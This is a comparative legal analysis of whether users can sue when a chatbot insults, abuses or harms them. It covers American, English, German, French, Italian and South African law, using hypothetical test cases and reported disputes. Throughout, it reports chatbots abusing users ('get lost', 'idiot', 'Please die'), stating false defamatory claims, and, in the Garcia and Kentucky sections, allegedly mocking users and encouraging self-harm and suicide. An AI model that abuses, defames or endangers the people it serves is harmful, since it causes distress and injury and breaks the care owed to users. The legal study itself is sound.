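American law does have a tort for distress without any loss of reputation, called intentional infliction of emotional distress. LSU Law's *Elements of Intentional Infliction of Emotional Distress* gives four elements, taken from a Missouri case:

- the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly;
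- the conduct was extreme and outrageous;
- it caused the claimant emotional distress;
- the distress was severe.

The second element excludes most insults. Under section 46 of the Restatement, conduct must go "beyond all possible bounds of decency", and a comment rules out liability for "mere insults, indignities, threats, annoyances, petty oppressions, or other trivialities". One reason is that liability for mere insults would create a great danger of frivolous claims, according to a warning quoted in a court opinion reproduced in vLex's *Breeden v. League Services*.

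*Slocum v. Food Fair Stores*, a 1958 Florida case, involved an insult much like Yuanbao's. When a customer asked a supermarket employee the price of an item, he told her to find out as best she could and said that she stank. She blamed the incident for a heart attack. The Florida Supreme Court held that she had no claim because she had not alleged facts showing that he meant his words to have "real meaning or serious effect" (text on Justia). Since she could not recover damages from the shop for a human employee's insult, a user whom a chatbot tells to get lost has little chance of succeeding.

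The man in test case A would lose in any event because his distress was not severe. In *Roberts v. Saylor*, as summarized by Lexplug, a doctor told a woman with whom he had a history of conflict that he disliked her. She was upset, nervous and scared but needed no medical or psychiatric care. The court rejected her claim both because his words were not outrageous enough and because her distress was not severe. The man was only annoyed for an evening, which is milder than what she felt.

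Gemini's "Please die" message to the student in Michigan is much closer to outrageous than Yuanbao's abuse, and a court could reasonably refuse to call it a mere insult. In test case C, the user could cite another comment in the Restatement, which treats conduct as more outrageous if the defendant knows that the victim is especially vulnerable. The conversation already mentioned his disability when the chatbot mocked him. But probably no person at the company knew about it, and he had asked for a merciless roast.

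### Train conductors and duellists

American courts made an early exception for passengers. Lexplug's *Gillespie v. Brooklyn Heights R. R. Co* concerns a streetcar conductor who refused to give a woman her change and called her a swindler. New York's highest court held in 1904 that she could recover for humiliation as well as for the missing money. Her contract with the railway entitled her to both transport and respectful treatment, and the company was liable for its employee's breach.

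Other courts extended the idea to hotels, theatres and telegraph offices. Under section 48 of the Restatement, common carriers, such as railways, and other public utilities are liable to patrons for gross insults by their employees if the insults reasonably offend. The victim doesn't have to show extreme and outrageous conduct or severe distress, so this test is far easier for an insulted user to meet.

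A user would have difficulty showing that a chatbot provider owes the duty. The Florida court attributed the rule to a special relationship, which could arise from a contract or from the nature of a public utility without competitors. Users have a contract with the provider, but so do customers of many ordinary businesses, and the court declined to impose the duty of courtesy on shops. Chatbot users can also open a competing app, while a passenger whom a conductor abuses halfway home has few alternatives. Scholars who wanted wider liability also had doubts about private insults. *Wallace v. Shoreham Hotel Corp* quotes Professor Seitz, who wrote in 1940 that people should "emotionally repel and forget private insults" that nobody else hears.

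The rule also refers to *servants*, the old legal word for employees, and a chatbot is not one. That matters less if a court follows *Gillespie*, where the company's duty to treat passengers with respect came from its contract with them. Suppose a railway replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot, and the chatbot calls a passenger a swindler for requesting a refund. It would be odd if this change released the railway from its duty of courtesy. A court might well apply section 48 to that insult but not to the same words from a general-purpose assistant.

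Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Virginia’s Insulting-Words Statute* traces the second exception to the state's Anti-Dueling Act of 1810, which offered insulted people a lawsuit in place of a fight. The Code of Virginia's *Action for insulting words* now lets a person sue over words that are usually understood as insults and that "tend to violence and breach of the peace". The West Virginia Code's *Insulting words* is nearly identical and also prevents a judge from using a demurrer, an early legal objection, to keep the claim from a jury.

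This kind of claim removes two obstacles in test case A. CounselStack's *Rolland v. Batchelder* confirms that written insults count as well as spoken ones. And in *Carwile v. Richmond Newspapers* (1954), Virginia's highest court treated the claim like one for libel or slander except that it requires no publication. (Several European countries also have insult laws that need no audience.)

The user still has to show that the words tend to cause violence. Virginia judges have disagreed about how strictly to apply this requirement. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *Insulting-Words Statute Satisfied if Words Defamatory Per Se* describes a court that allowed a claim over an accusation of theft, although the woman accused was not present, and notes that the court did not discuss an earlier state supreme court decision requiring an actual tendency to violence. Constitutional law favours a strict test.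 Judge Harrison upheld a similar Virginia criminal statute, but he confined it to abuse spoken face to face and likely to make the listener react violently, to keep it within the First Amendment.

A user insulted by a chatbot has nobody to fight, but he could argue that the civil statute refers to how people usually understand the words, so a court should ask whether they would start a fight if one person said them to another. An obscenity about someone's mother, like the one on the Xi'an greeting, might pass that test, but "get lost" would not. The argument follows the statute's wording closely but has little to do with its purpose of preventing duels. A court that takes that purpose or the First Amendment seriously would probably reject it.

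### English law on distress and harassment

An English claimant might begin with *Wilkinson v Downton* (1897). Downton told a woman, as a practical joke, that her husband had broken both legs in an accident. The shock made her ill for weeks. The judge held Downton liable because he had wilfully done something calculated to harm her, although he had neither touched nor defamed her.

The UK Supreme Court restated this tort in *Rhodes v OPO* (2015). A mother had tried to stop the pianist James Rhodes from publishing a memoir about his sexual abuse as a child because she feared it would harm their son. The court allowed publication and set out three requirements. The defendant must direct words or conduct at the claimant without justification or reasonable excuse. The defendant must intend to cause physical harm or severe mental or emotional distress, and recklessness is not enough. The claimant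 must suffer physical harm or a recognised psychiatric illness as a result.

Test case A meets neither the second requirement nor the third. The woman in test case B has a diagnosed illness, but her claim fails for lack of intention unless someone at the company wanted to distress her. The court also rejected the older practice of *imputing* an intention to cause harm merely because harm was likely. Judges may still *infer* from the evidence that a defendant actually intended harm, but a provider that says its model malfunctioned will usually have a good answer.

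The Protection from Harassment Act 1997 is more promising for her. It forbids a course of conduct that amounts to harassment if the defendant "knows or ought to know" that it does. When there is a single victim, the conduct must occur on at least two occasions, and it can include speech. The victim can recover damages for anxiety and financial loss without proving an illness, and can ask the court to order the defendant to stop. In *Majrowski v Guy's and St Thomas's NHS Trust* (2006), the House of Lords, then the highest court, distinguished merely unattractive or unreasonable conduct from conduct that is "oppressive and unacceptable".

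One rude reply about a spreadsheet is not a course of conduct. Jianghan, who received two abusive replies from Yuanbao within two hours, could argue that they were two occasions, but a judge might treat them as one episode and would probably not find the conduct oppressive. Several weeks of nightly belittling would easily meet the statute's minimum of two occasions, though the provider would reply that nobody at the company was pursuing the user.

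British Gas made a related argument in *Ferguson v British Gas Trading* (2009). For months after Lisa Ferguson moved to another supplier, the company sent her bills and letters threatening to cut off her gas, sue her and report her to credit agencies. It asked the Court of Appeal to throw out her harassment claim, arguing among other things that she should have taken the letters less seriously because a computer had generated them. The court refused. One judge answered that real people had programmed the computer and entered material into it, and that the company's system had allowed the conduct to happen.

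The decision helps an insulted user because it concerns a company's automated messages, with no identified employee who meant to upset anyone. The important difference from test case B is that British Gas had written its threats in advance and its computer sent them to the wrong person, whereas a chatbot's provider wrote none of the insults. The provider could also cite *Hayes v Willoughby* (2013), in which the Supreme Court described harassment as a "persistent and deliberate" course of conduct. The claimant would do best to rely on what the provider ought to have known, for example because its own monitoring flagged the conversations or because she had complained.

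### Does the First Amendment protect the insult?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits private lawsuits as well as criminal laws, because a court that awards damages for speech is using state power. In Falwell's case, the jury rejected his libel claim but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court overturned the award in 1988, holding that a public figure could not avoid the limits on libel by suing for emotional distress instead.

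*The case for treating adults as adults*, from the American free-speech organisation FIRE, applies similar reasoning to chatbots. It argues that AI is an expressive tool, like the printing press, and that a prompt reflects the user's own expressive choice. Courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for the psychological effects of rap lyrics or televised violence on people who chose to listen or watch. FIRE fears that liability would force companies to remove anything that might disturb their most vulnerable users, leaving every adult with a chatbot suitable for someone on suicide watch.

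That concern is serious when a chatbot discusses death, religion or politics, or writes a cruel character for a novelist. It also has some force in test case C, where the user wanted harsh jokes and many others enjoy them. It is much weaker when a man asks for help with a spreadsheet and gets abuse, because he did not choose to hear it and a ruling in his favour would not deprive anyone of an idea. A message that addresses one person and draws on what he has just disclosed also differs from rap lyrics. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the Supreme Court protected hateful picketing near a soldier's funeral largely because the signs addressed matters of public concern, which a reply calling one user an idiot does not do.

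Lawyers also disagree about whether machine output counts as speech. A provider can argue that it expresses its views through its choice of training data and its instructions on tone, and that users have a right to receive the result. A claimant can answer that no person held the thought or chose to communicate it. In 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a companion chatbot's output was protected speech. *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that American courts should hold the companies responsible for harm their chatbots cause.

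An American provider that gave the same explanation as Tencent did in January would struggle to use this defence. It could not easily present an insult as its own expression after calling it an unintended anomaly and immediately disowning it. The provider would do better to rely on its users' interest in receiving uncensored answers, though that interest is weakest when nobody asked for the insult.

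### Who created the words?

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main legal protection for American websites. Under it, courts may not treat the provider of an online service as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider", so a victim can usually sue the person who wrote a defamatory post but not the platform that carried it. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information.

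A chatbot provider can argue that its model is a sophisticated search engine that only rearranges other people's words, since the training text came from the internet and the prompt came from the user. This argument is reasonable when the chatbot accurately quotes an insulting web page. It is weaker when the chatbot answers a question about code with a new insult, because nobody else wrote that sentence. The provider or developer also shaped the model's tone in training, which makes it hard to deny even partial responsibility. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230 as members of Congress, have said that it does not cover what generative AI creates.

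The argument for immunity is slightly stronger for the roast in test case C, because the user supplied the photograph and the instruction to be merciless, but he did not supply the jokes about his disability. In test case D, the shop owner asked for a greeting, so the obscenity can hardly count as her contribution.

In its *Starbuck* motion, Google argued about publication, malice and damages but did not rely on Section 230, so whether that defence applies remains open in the chatbot defamation cases. As EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains, a federal appeals court ruled in August 2026 that Meta could not immediately appeal after losing a Section 230 argument in a case about social media design. In the western states that court covers, a provider whose Section 230 defence fails early may have to go through the whole case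 before it can appeal.

### Finding intent when nobody chose the words

Most of these claims depend on somebody's state of mind. Software is not a legal person, so the claimant has to look to the state of mind of the people who built and ran the product. Adams cites the rule for defamation by organisations, which requires a public figure to "bring home" actual malice to the person or persons responsible for the publication, so knowledge spread across the company is not enough.

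American tort law treats people as intending a result if they know that it is substantially certain to follow from what they do. A claimant might therefore argue that the provider of a popular chatbot intends its insults, because the provider can be practically certain that the chatbot will insult somebody this week, even if insults are very rare. But the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* suggests limiting the principle to harm to a particular person or a small group. Otherwise a builder would be treated as intending the accidents that statistics predict on any large construction project. In *Walters*, Cason similarly refused to treat general knowledge that ChatGPT makes mistakes as negligence.

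Recklessness is easier to prove than intention, and it is enough for the American distress tort, though not for the English one in *Rhodes*. A manager who learns that a companion chatbot tells a particular user every night that her friends despise her, and decides to leave it running, has disregarded an obvious risk to a known person. So has a company that releases a roast feature after its engineers report that it keeps attacking users' disabilities. In both examples, the intention or recklessness lies in a human decision about the product, even though no person wrote the insults.

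Starbuck also alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called this theory sensational but would not discard it before the parties had exchanged evidence. Such an admission is weak evidence, because a model can produce a confession in response to a leading question just as it can produce a false criminal record, and ordinary training does not give it reliable knowledge of its makers' motives. Internal emails, test results and design documents would be far more convincing.

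His letters to Google are better evidence than the supposed confession, but they prove little unless they reached the people who could act on them. Google argued that notifying its legal department did not show what its engineers knew. Adams would not assume that the legal department had no part in policing the output, since managing such a product is a team effort. An insulted user can avoid some of this argument by reporting the abuse both by letter and through the product's feedback tool, and keeping dated copies.

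## Do European honour and dignity laws cover an insult by a machine?

A defamation claim in America or England fails if only the user saw the insult. Under laws in Germany, France, Italy and South Africa, contemptuous words wrong the person addressed, even if nobody else hears or reads them. But legislators and judges developed these laws for people who meant to insult someone, and usually no person intends the insult when a chatbot abuses its user.

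### Insults that need no audience

Section 185 of Germany's Criminal Code makes insult a crime. Under the current text, quoted in English in The Left Berlin's *Inciting Hatred and Slinging Insults*, the penalty is a fine or up to one year in prison, rising to two years if the offender insults someone publicly, in a meeting, by disseminating content or by means of an assault. The section does not define an insult. According to a teaching outline from Universität Tübingen (2025), it is an expression of disrespect or low regard for a person, and expressing it to the victim alone is enough.

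German criminal law requires the offender to act intentionally, but conditional intent is enough. This means the offender saw that the words might convey contempt and accepted that possibility. Prosecutors take up such cases only if doing so is in the public interest, according to the Library of Congress (2017), but victims can prosecute privately.

An insulted user would probably prefer a civil claim. Since 1954, German courts have recognised a general right of personality, which they derive from the constitution's guarantees of dignity and free development. Section 823(1) of the Civil Code allows damages for intentional or negligent infringement of that right. Section 823(2) allows damages for breach of a protective statute, including section 185, but a claimant relying on section 185 must prove intent. Courts award money for non-financial harm only if the infringement is serious and no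 other remedy would adequately compensate for it. They consider the infringement's gravity and reach, the infringer's motive and the degree of fault.

French law distinguishes public insults from non-public ones. Service-Public's *Insult* (2023), a page on the French government's information site, defines an insult as words or another expression addressed to a person "with the intention of hurting or offending" them, without alleging a specific fact. A non-public insult can be one that only its target sees or hears. The fine for a non-public insult is €38, compared with €12,000 for a public one, but it rises to €1,500 if the insult is discriminatory, for instance about a disability. The victim normally has three months to complain and can ask the criminal court for damages. The maximum fine for a company is five times higher, so only €190 for an ordinary non-public insult.

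Insulting a person to their face or in a message addressed to them (*ingiuria*) was a crime in Italy until 2016. Legislative Decree 7 of that year made it a civil wrong, which still requires intent and expressly includes electronic messages. A court that awards the victim damages also imposes a civil penalty of €100 to €8,000, or €200 to €12,000 if the insult attributes a specific fact to the victim or is made in front of other people. The penalty goes to a public fund.

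### The Roman action and its South African descendant

These laws owe much to the Roman wrong of *iniuria*. The Twelve Tables, Rome's earliest code, set a fixed payment of 25 asses, a small bronze coin, for minor assaults. The Roman writer Aulus Gellius tells of a rich man, Lucius Veratius, who slapped strangers for fun while a slave followed and paid each of them the fixed sum. A €190 fine would be similarly insignificant to a large chatbot provider. Gellius says the praetors, the magistrates in charge of civil justice, responded to Veratius by having the amount assessed in each case. The later action, the *actio iniuriarum*, covered contemptuous words as well as blows.

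In Roman law, liability for *iniuria*, the wrong that included insult, depended partly on the wrongdoer's state of mind. The jurist Ulpian, quoted in Justinian's *Digest*, wrote that a madman or a young child can suffer an *iniuria* but cannot commit one. A chatbot provider could make almost the same argument about its chatbot.

Dutch settlers took this law to South Africa, where it still applies. A claimant there must prove a wrongful and intentional infringement of dignity, but doesn't need to show that anyone else saw it. The claimant's feelings must have been hurt, but in *Delange v Costa* (1989) the country's highest appeal court held that the conduct must also be wrongful by an objective standard, so an unusually sensitive person cannot sue over every slight.

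South African courts have already relaxed the requirement of intent for some companies. In *National Media v Bogoshi* (1998), a defamation case, the court held that a careless newspaper cannot escape liability by showing that it lacked intent. An insulted user could ask for a similar rule for chatbot providers. The court would have to extend the rule from defamation to dignity and from the press to software, and a provider would reply that it does not choose its chatbot's words the way a newspaper chooses what it prints.

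### Why Germany has a law of insult and America mostly doesn't

In *Enforcing Civility and Respect* (Yale Law Journal, 2000), the American legal scholar James Whitman attributes these differences to the history of social rank. He distinguishes reputation from honour, which is an interest in being treated with respect in private as well as in public. American law generally protects only reputation. In Germany and France, honour once belonged to aristocrats, who defended it in duels. Whitman argues that these societies became more equal by extending aristocratic respect to everyone, whereas American society did so by doing without it.

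France kept a "merely vestigial" law of insult and relies more on manners, which schools teach. In Germany, people take rudeness to court. Whitman cites a Hamburg newspaper's list of what insults had cost drivers, including 2,200 marks for showing the middle finger and 150 for "stupid cow". People have even sued, sometimes successfully, over being addressed with the informal word for "you".

Whitman's own evidence limits this contrast, since German prosecutors and judges try to restrict insult law and very few complaints reach a judgment. He concedes that the law has "a far richer life in the popular mind" than in court. American law is also less simple than he suggests. The streetcar company in *Gillespie* had to pay for its conductor's insult, and Virginia's insulting-words statute grew out of duelling, as German insult law partly did. Oman's *The Honor of Private Law* defends American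 private law as a whole as a way for people to vindicate their insulted honour by fighting back in court.

Whitman also makes the contentious claim that the Nazis were largely responsible for extending honour to everyone they counted as German, and that this helped form the modern law. Gerald Neuman, an American human rights scholar, published a sceptical reply in 2003. Whitman's observation that the rules protect an outward show of respect matters more to an insulted user than where the rules came from. He calls politeness "a realm of form and not of inner conviction", in which even an insincere apology counts. If the law protects the form, it is not obvious that abuse should be exempt just because no contempt lay behind the words.

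### If nobody meant it, who insulted the user?

The provider's best defence in all four countries runs as follows:

1. An insult is a legal wrong only if someone intentionally expressed contempt for the victim.
2. The software produced the contemptuous words, but it is not a legal person and has no intention that the law recognises.
3. Nobody at the company chose the words or knew that the user would receive them.
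4. A company's intentions are those of the people who act for it.
5. Therefore nobody committed the wrong.

Section 185, the French offence, the Italian civil wrong and, subject to any extension of *Bogoshi*, the South African action all require intent. Germany's general right of personality also covers negligence, through section 823(1). This is the main reason an insulted user has better prospects in a German civil court than in a criminal one.

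A French user has more difficulty getting around the requirement of intent. French law generally requires anyone who causes damage through fault to repair it, but in 2000 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, held that victims cannot use that rule for abuses of free expression that the Press Act of 1881 already punishes. The ruling may not apply directly to non-public insult, which is covered by the Penal Code rather than the Press Act. A provider would still argue that a user shouldn't be able to avoid proving intent by calling the same insult negligence.

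The second premise is hard to dispute in law. The third usually holds for a first, unexpected insult but becomes doubtful once employees know of a pattern. If a manager learns that a chatbot abuses users who repeatedly reject its answers, and leaves it running because a fix would be expensive, a German prosecutor could argue that the manager accepted further insults. The manager would answer that he hoped they would not recur, which is negligence rather than conditional intent. Knowing that a popular model will insult somebody this week is weaker evidence of intent, since a company that trains its model to be polite and filters its replies is trying to prevent insults.

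A prosecutor in Germany or France has to find a person with the necessary state of mind to bring a criminal case over a chatbot's insult. German criminal law punishes only human beings, although companies can face administrative fines for their managers' offences. France can convict a company, but only for an offence that one of its organs or representatives committed on its behalf.

The defence therefore works well against punishment, less well against a civil claim for negligence, and least well against an order to stop, which a German claimant can seek without proving fault.

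### Can words insult without a speaker?

A provider could go further and deny that there was an insult at all. *Should We Be Offended by AI Slurs*, by A. Bilal Aytekin of the University of Belgrade Faculty of Law, discusses this argument using the work of the philosophers of language J. L. Austin and John Searle. Austin studied what people do *in* saying something, such as promising, warning or insulting. Searle argued that computation has no intentionality of its own, so a program's words are not about anything for the program. On this view, a chatbot that outputs "you idiot" has produced the text of an insult without insulting anyone, as a parrot does when it repeats a swear word.

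Aytekin contrasts this with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's idea of "mind-less morality". Floridi holds that an artificial system can count as a moral agent, at a suitable level of description, if it interacts with its surroundings, acts autonomously and adapts, even without feelings or free will. Aytekin also argues that demeaning words hurt whoever receives them and carry their history even if a machine generated them. He concludes that people should not take offence at the AI, but may rightly take offence at what its output represents, including failures of data and design.

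His argument is strongest for the slurs he mainly has in mind. A racist word can degrade its target because of how people have used it for generations, even when software produces it. "Get lost" has no comparable history, and much of its sting comes from the thought that someone wants you gone. Even if a chatbot is a kind of moral agent, as Floridi holds, it cannot pay damages, so a court still needs a reason to hold the company responsible.

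German civil courts, by contrast, ask how an impartial and reasonable audience would understand the words, regardless of what the speaker intended or how the victim took them. "You are an idiot" has an obvious meaning under that test. But courts also consider context, and a provider will argue that a reasonable user who knows he is typing to software would recognise the insult as a malfunction. That is a decent argument when an office assistant suddenly swears while the user is working on a spreadsheet. It is much less convincing for a companion chatbot, because the provider designed it so that users would treat its words as coming from someone.

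### German courts on what chatbots say

No German court appears to have ruled on a chatbot that insulted its user. Several German courts have decided who is liable for false statements by AI, and their reasoning is relevant to the second and third premises of the provider's defence.

On 6 August 2025, Grok replied in German to a user on X with a list of organisations that it said relied heavily on state funding. It claimed that Campact, a campaigning association, received a large share of its money from the federal government. Campact denied this, and xAI presented no evidence for the claim. LG Hamburg (2025), the city's regional court, issued a preliminary order against repeating it, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. The judges held that AI authorship did not make the statement lawful. xAI had to answer for it as operator of the account, because by presenting the output there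 it had at least adopted the statement as its own. They added that users would give Grok's statements special weight, since Grok itself described them as based on facts. (Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* has an English summary.)

The Hamburg reasoning is only a few lines long. LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, explained the point much more fully on 28 May 2026. Google's autocomplete suggested searching for a publishing house together with the German word for "scam". For that search, Google's AI overview described the publisher as known for dubious business practices and connected it with companies to which it had no link. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February and, after an email address did not accept their message, used its online form. A search eight days later still produced much the same text.

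Google argued that it merely displayed information from other people's websites and should be liable only if it ignored a notice of an obvious infringement. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. It treated the output as Google's own statement, since Google had introduced the AI, offered it to users and alone could influence its algorithms. Google therefore could not rely on the exemption for hosting services in the EU's Digital Services Act. The court also noted that a narrower rule would leave victims with nobody to sue, since the websites' owners had never made the claims.

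This reasoning fits an insult in a private chat at least as well. When a chatbot tells a user who asked about code to get lost, no website or third party has addressed those words to him. Unlike xAI, though, the provider of a private chat doesn't present the reply on a public account, and it has less reason to expect readers to take a burst of swearing as its own view. In private chats, the Munich court's reliance on control over the AI would probably matter more than the Hamburg court's idea of adoption.

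Google also argued that people know AI answers need checking. The court replied that being able to disprove a statement does not normally free anyone from liability for it. Under that reasoning, warnings that AI answers may be wrong are less useful to a company than they were to OpenAI in *Walters*.

Insults are opinions rather than factual claims, and German law usually protects opinions more strongly, even harsh ones. The Munich court still prohibited the opinion that the publisher's practices were dubious, because the facts behind it were false and because it came from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction. The court said Google could invoke freedom of expression in principle, but that offering AI answers was mainly a business activity. The reason about conviction helps an insulted user, because a provider that denies anyone held the contempt weakens its own claim that free speech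 protects the words.

Other German courts have reached compatible results. Schebitz (2026), in *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen*, reports an interim order from Aachen for a senior hospital doctor whom Google's AI Mode had falsely described as a convicted sex offender, apparently after confusing him with another former manager at the same hospital. In Hamm, a higher court ruled on a beauty-treatment company whose website chatbot had credited its doctors with specialist qualifications they did not have. HÄRTING's *A chatbot gone astray* explains that the court treated the chatbot's replies as the company's own conduct under competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) adds that the court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. The ruling would help a user whose provider had licensed its model from another developer, because the beauty company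 was liable for a chatbot it used to speak to customers.

None of this is settled. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the Hamm ruling was not final as of June 2026, and the court had allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Europe Sun's *German court holds Google responsible for AI search errors* reported that Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling. All four cases concerned false information that could mislead other people. A judge could accept all four rulings and still hold that a single rude reply, read only by its target, is too trivial for the law.

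### Orders to stop and the limits of money

The Munich court stated that an order to stop does not depend on fault. It requires an unlawful infringement, a defendant responsible for it and a danger of repetition. German courts usually presume that danger from the first infringement, which makes an order easier to get than in China, where the user would have to show that the chatbot might insult him again. The defendant can normally rebut the presumption only by signing an undertaking to pay a penalty for any repetition. Google had not signed one. Its overview had changed by the time of the ruling, but the court found this insufficient because nobody could be sure the algorithms would not produce the old claims again.

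A chatbot provider can hardly be sure either. If it signs an undertaking, it promises something it can't guarantee. If it refuses, the presumption stands and a court may order it to stop. The dilemma is less severe because a German court, though it can grant the order without fault, can fine a company for breaching it only if the company was at fault. A provider that had taken every reasonable precaution before the next insult should therefore escape the fine.

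The Munich judges also thought that a duty to check the content of an AI statement might arise only once someone has pointed out a possible infringement. They left the question open because the publisher had complained before it sued. A user who goes straight to court after one insult could lose on this point, or at least face an argument that he should have written to the provider first.

Negligence matters mainly for compensation. Treating the output as the provider's statement doesn't show that the provider was careless, so the user still has to explain what a careful provider would have done, such as filtering obvious abuse or responding to earlier complaints. Even a careless provider owes no compensation for hurt feelings unless the infringement was serious.

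### The spreadsheet and the roast

The man in test case A has suffered the kind of wrong that section 185 describes, apart from the missing intent. "Idiot" is a standard example of an insult, and he needs no witness. A criminal complaint would still almost certainly fail, as would French, Italian and South African claims that depend on intent. In a German civil court, he could ask for an order to stop, arguing that the words were the provider's own. The outcome would depend on whether the judge saw the reply as contempt or a malfunction, and on whether one such reply was more than trivial. Jianghan would have a better case because Yuanbao sent him abuse again within two hours.

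He would almost certainly receive no money for an annoying evening. Legal costs may matter more to him, because the losing side in a German lawsuit generally pays them, as xAI had to in Hamburg. He would therefore pay little in the end if his claim were strong, but losing a weak one could cost him far more than the insult justified.

Test case C depends on consent. Ulpian wrote in the same part of the *Digest* that no *iniuria* is done to a willing person, and modern insult law follows the same rule. The user asked for a merciless roast, so the jokes about his haircut did not wrong him in any of the four countries. As under Chinese law, his consent probably did not extend to the disability.

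Intent is a little easier to find here than in test case A, since the provider knew that the chatbot would mock people who asked for a roast. That does not amount to an intention to mock this man's disability, unless somebody at the company knew the feature mocked disabilities and accepted it. If a French prosecutor could prove that intention, the insult would count as discriminatory, and the maximum fine for a company would be €7,500. In France, provocation can excuse an ordinary insult but not a discriminatory one.

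In Germany, as in China, the user could argue that the provider was negligent because cruelty is a foreseeable risk of a roast. Mocking a disability is also more serious than calling someone an idiot. However, only he saw the jokes, he had invited harsh ones, and a broad prohibition would harm other users' interest in satire. A German court might award him a modest sum, but it is more likely to order the provider to stop. The order could be narrow, requiring the provider only to keep his disability out of the chatbot's jokes about him.

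## What changes when the abuse causes psychological injury?

A user whose chatbot makes her ill has a much stronger claim than one who is only offended, because all the legal systems compared here protect health more firmly than feelings. In China, the factors that might lead a court to excuse a rude reply do not apply to injuries to health, and Article 1004 of the Civil Code protects mental as well as physical health. Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code also expressly protects health. An illness brings treatment costs and lost wages, which a court can measure, and it may let the user claim under product liability. But she also has to prove that the chatbot caused her illness.

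### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American case about a chatbot and a user's mental health involved affection rather than abuse. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the companion app Character.AI in April 2023. He talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones* and wrote in his journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one of them. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida recounted what followed, taking his mother's allegations as true, as a court must at that stage. He became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and gave up basketball. His schoolwork declined, and a therapist diagnosed anxiety and a disruptive mood disorder. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after exchanging messages with the character.

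His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway dismissed only the emotional-distress claim. She wrote that outrageous conduct in Florida "typically requires offensive physical contact", whereas Sewell had met the characters only through a screen. She added that the conduct was directed at him, not at his mother. If the tort normally requires physical contact, a chatbot could hardly ever commit it in Florida, however ill it made its user. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Goldman calls the ruling extremely dangerous for the AI industry, but he too wanted the judge to explain more fully why the conduct was not outrageous.

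Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech. She then had to decide whether the app was a product. American courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, so a reader can't bring a product claim over the ideas in a book. However, a Florida trial court had accepted a product claim that the ride service Lyft's app distracted a driver, because the alleged defect was in the app and not in any ideas it conveyed.

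Conway divided Garcia's complaint in the same way. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims arose from the app's design, but not where they arose from ideas or expressions within the app. Garcia had criticised the design for failing to confirm users' ages, lacking a way to report problems, giving characters human mannerisms and not letting users exclude indecent content.

The negligence claim survived because Florida law requires anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, to take precautions. An adult user could rely on the same rule. Garcia had argued that the company owed Sewell a special duty because it controlled the app, but Conway noted that she cited no authority for this.

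### Google as an alleged contributor

Google's position matters to any user whose provider relies on another company's model. Character.AI's founders worked on Google's language model LaMDA before leaving to start the company. Google later supplied Character.AI with cloud computing and specialised chips. In August 2024, Google agreed to a $2.7 billion licensing deal and rehired the founders.

Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. In Florida, a component maker is liable if its part was itself defective and caused the harm, or if it substantially participated in integrating a part into the finished product and the integration made that product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and computing power without which it could not have existed. Conway thought this was enough, if true, though it would not be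 enough that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published.

Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. The claim required Google to have actual knowledge, which she thought a court could infer from internal reports about LaMDA's dangers. Google strongly disagreed, and a spokesperson quoted by the Free Speech Center said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component part of it.

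Goldman fears that any company that lets others build on its model could become strictly liable for what they build. The order relies heavily on close, tailored cooperation, so a developer that only sells access on standard terms has a better defence than Google had. It could still be liable if the claimant showed that the model itself was defective. If Yuanbao had belittled a user while running on DeepSeek's model, an American claimant would want to know whether the insults came from DeepSeek's training or from something Tencent added.

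Character.AI and Google settled the case and four related ones in January 2026, according to Xin Yanyan and colleagues (2026) in *Are We Still Rational People?*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They overstate the settlement's significance by calling it a judicial precedent for holding platforms responsible, because no court found that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death. They also credit Conway with narrowing Section 230, but she did not rule on it in her order.

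### The insults alleged in Kentucky

Kentucky's lawsuit against Character.AI is closer to test case B, because some of the alleged outputs were contemptuous. The state's attorney general filed a heavily redacted complaint in January 2026 and an unredacted version on 7 October. Horwitz (2026) reports in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* that the unredacted version describes a chatbot that called a user who felt low about their appearance "ugly as hell" and "a whale". In March 2025 another user emailed the company's help centre to report an aggressive chatbot that had allegedly called them "just a kid who have mental illness" and encouraged suicide. Kentucky says at least some of the users in its examples were children.

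No court has tested any of this. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear, so a user might have asked for an abusive character, for instance. Character.AI did not immediately comment, but has said it prioritises users' safety. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) reports trying the app in October and being unable to reproduce the behaviour. This is weak evidence about how the app behaved in 2025, because the company had added safeguards before that test.

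The email may be the most useful item for a later claimant. If it is genuine, somebody told the company about an abusive chatbot, and a user who later suffered similar abuse could ask what the company did in response.

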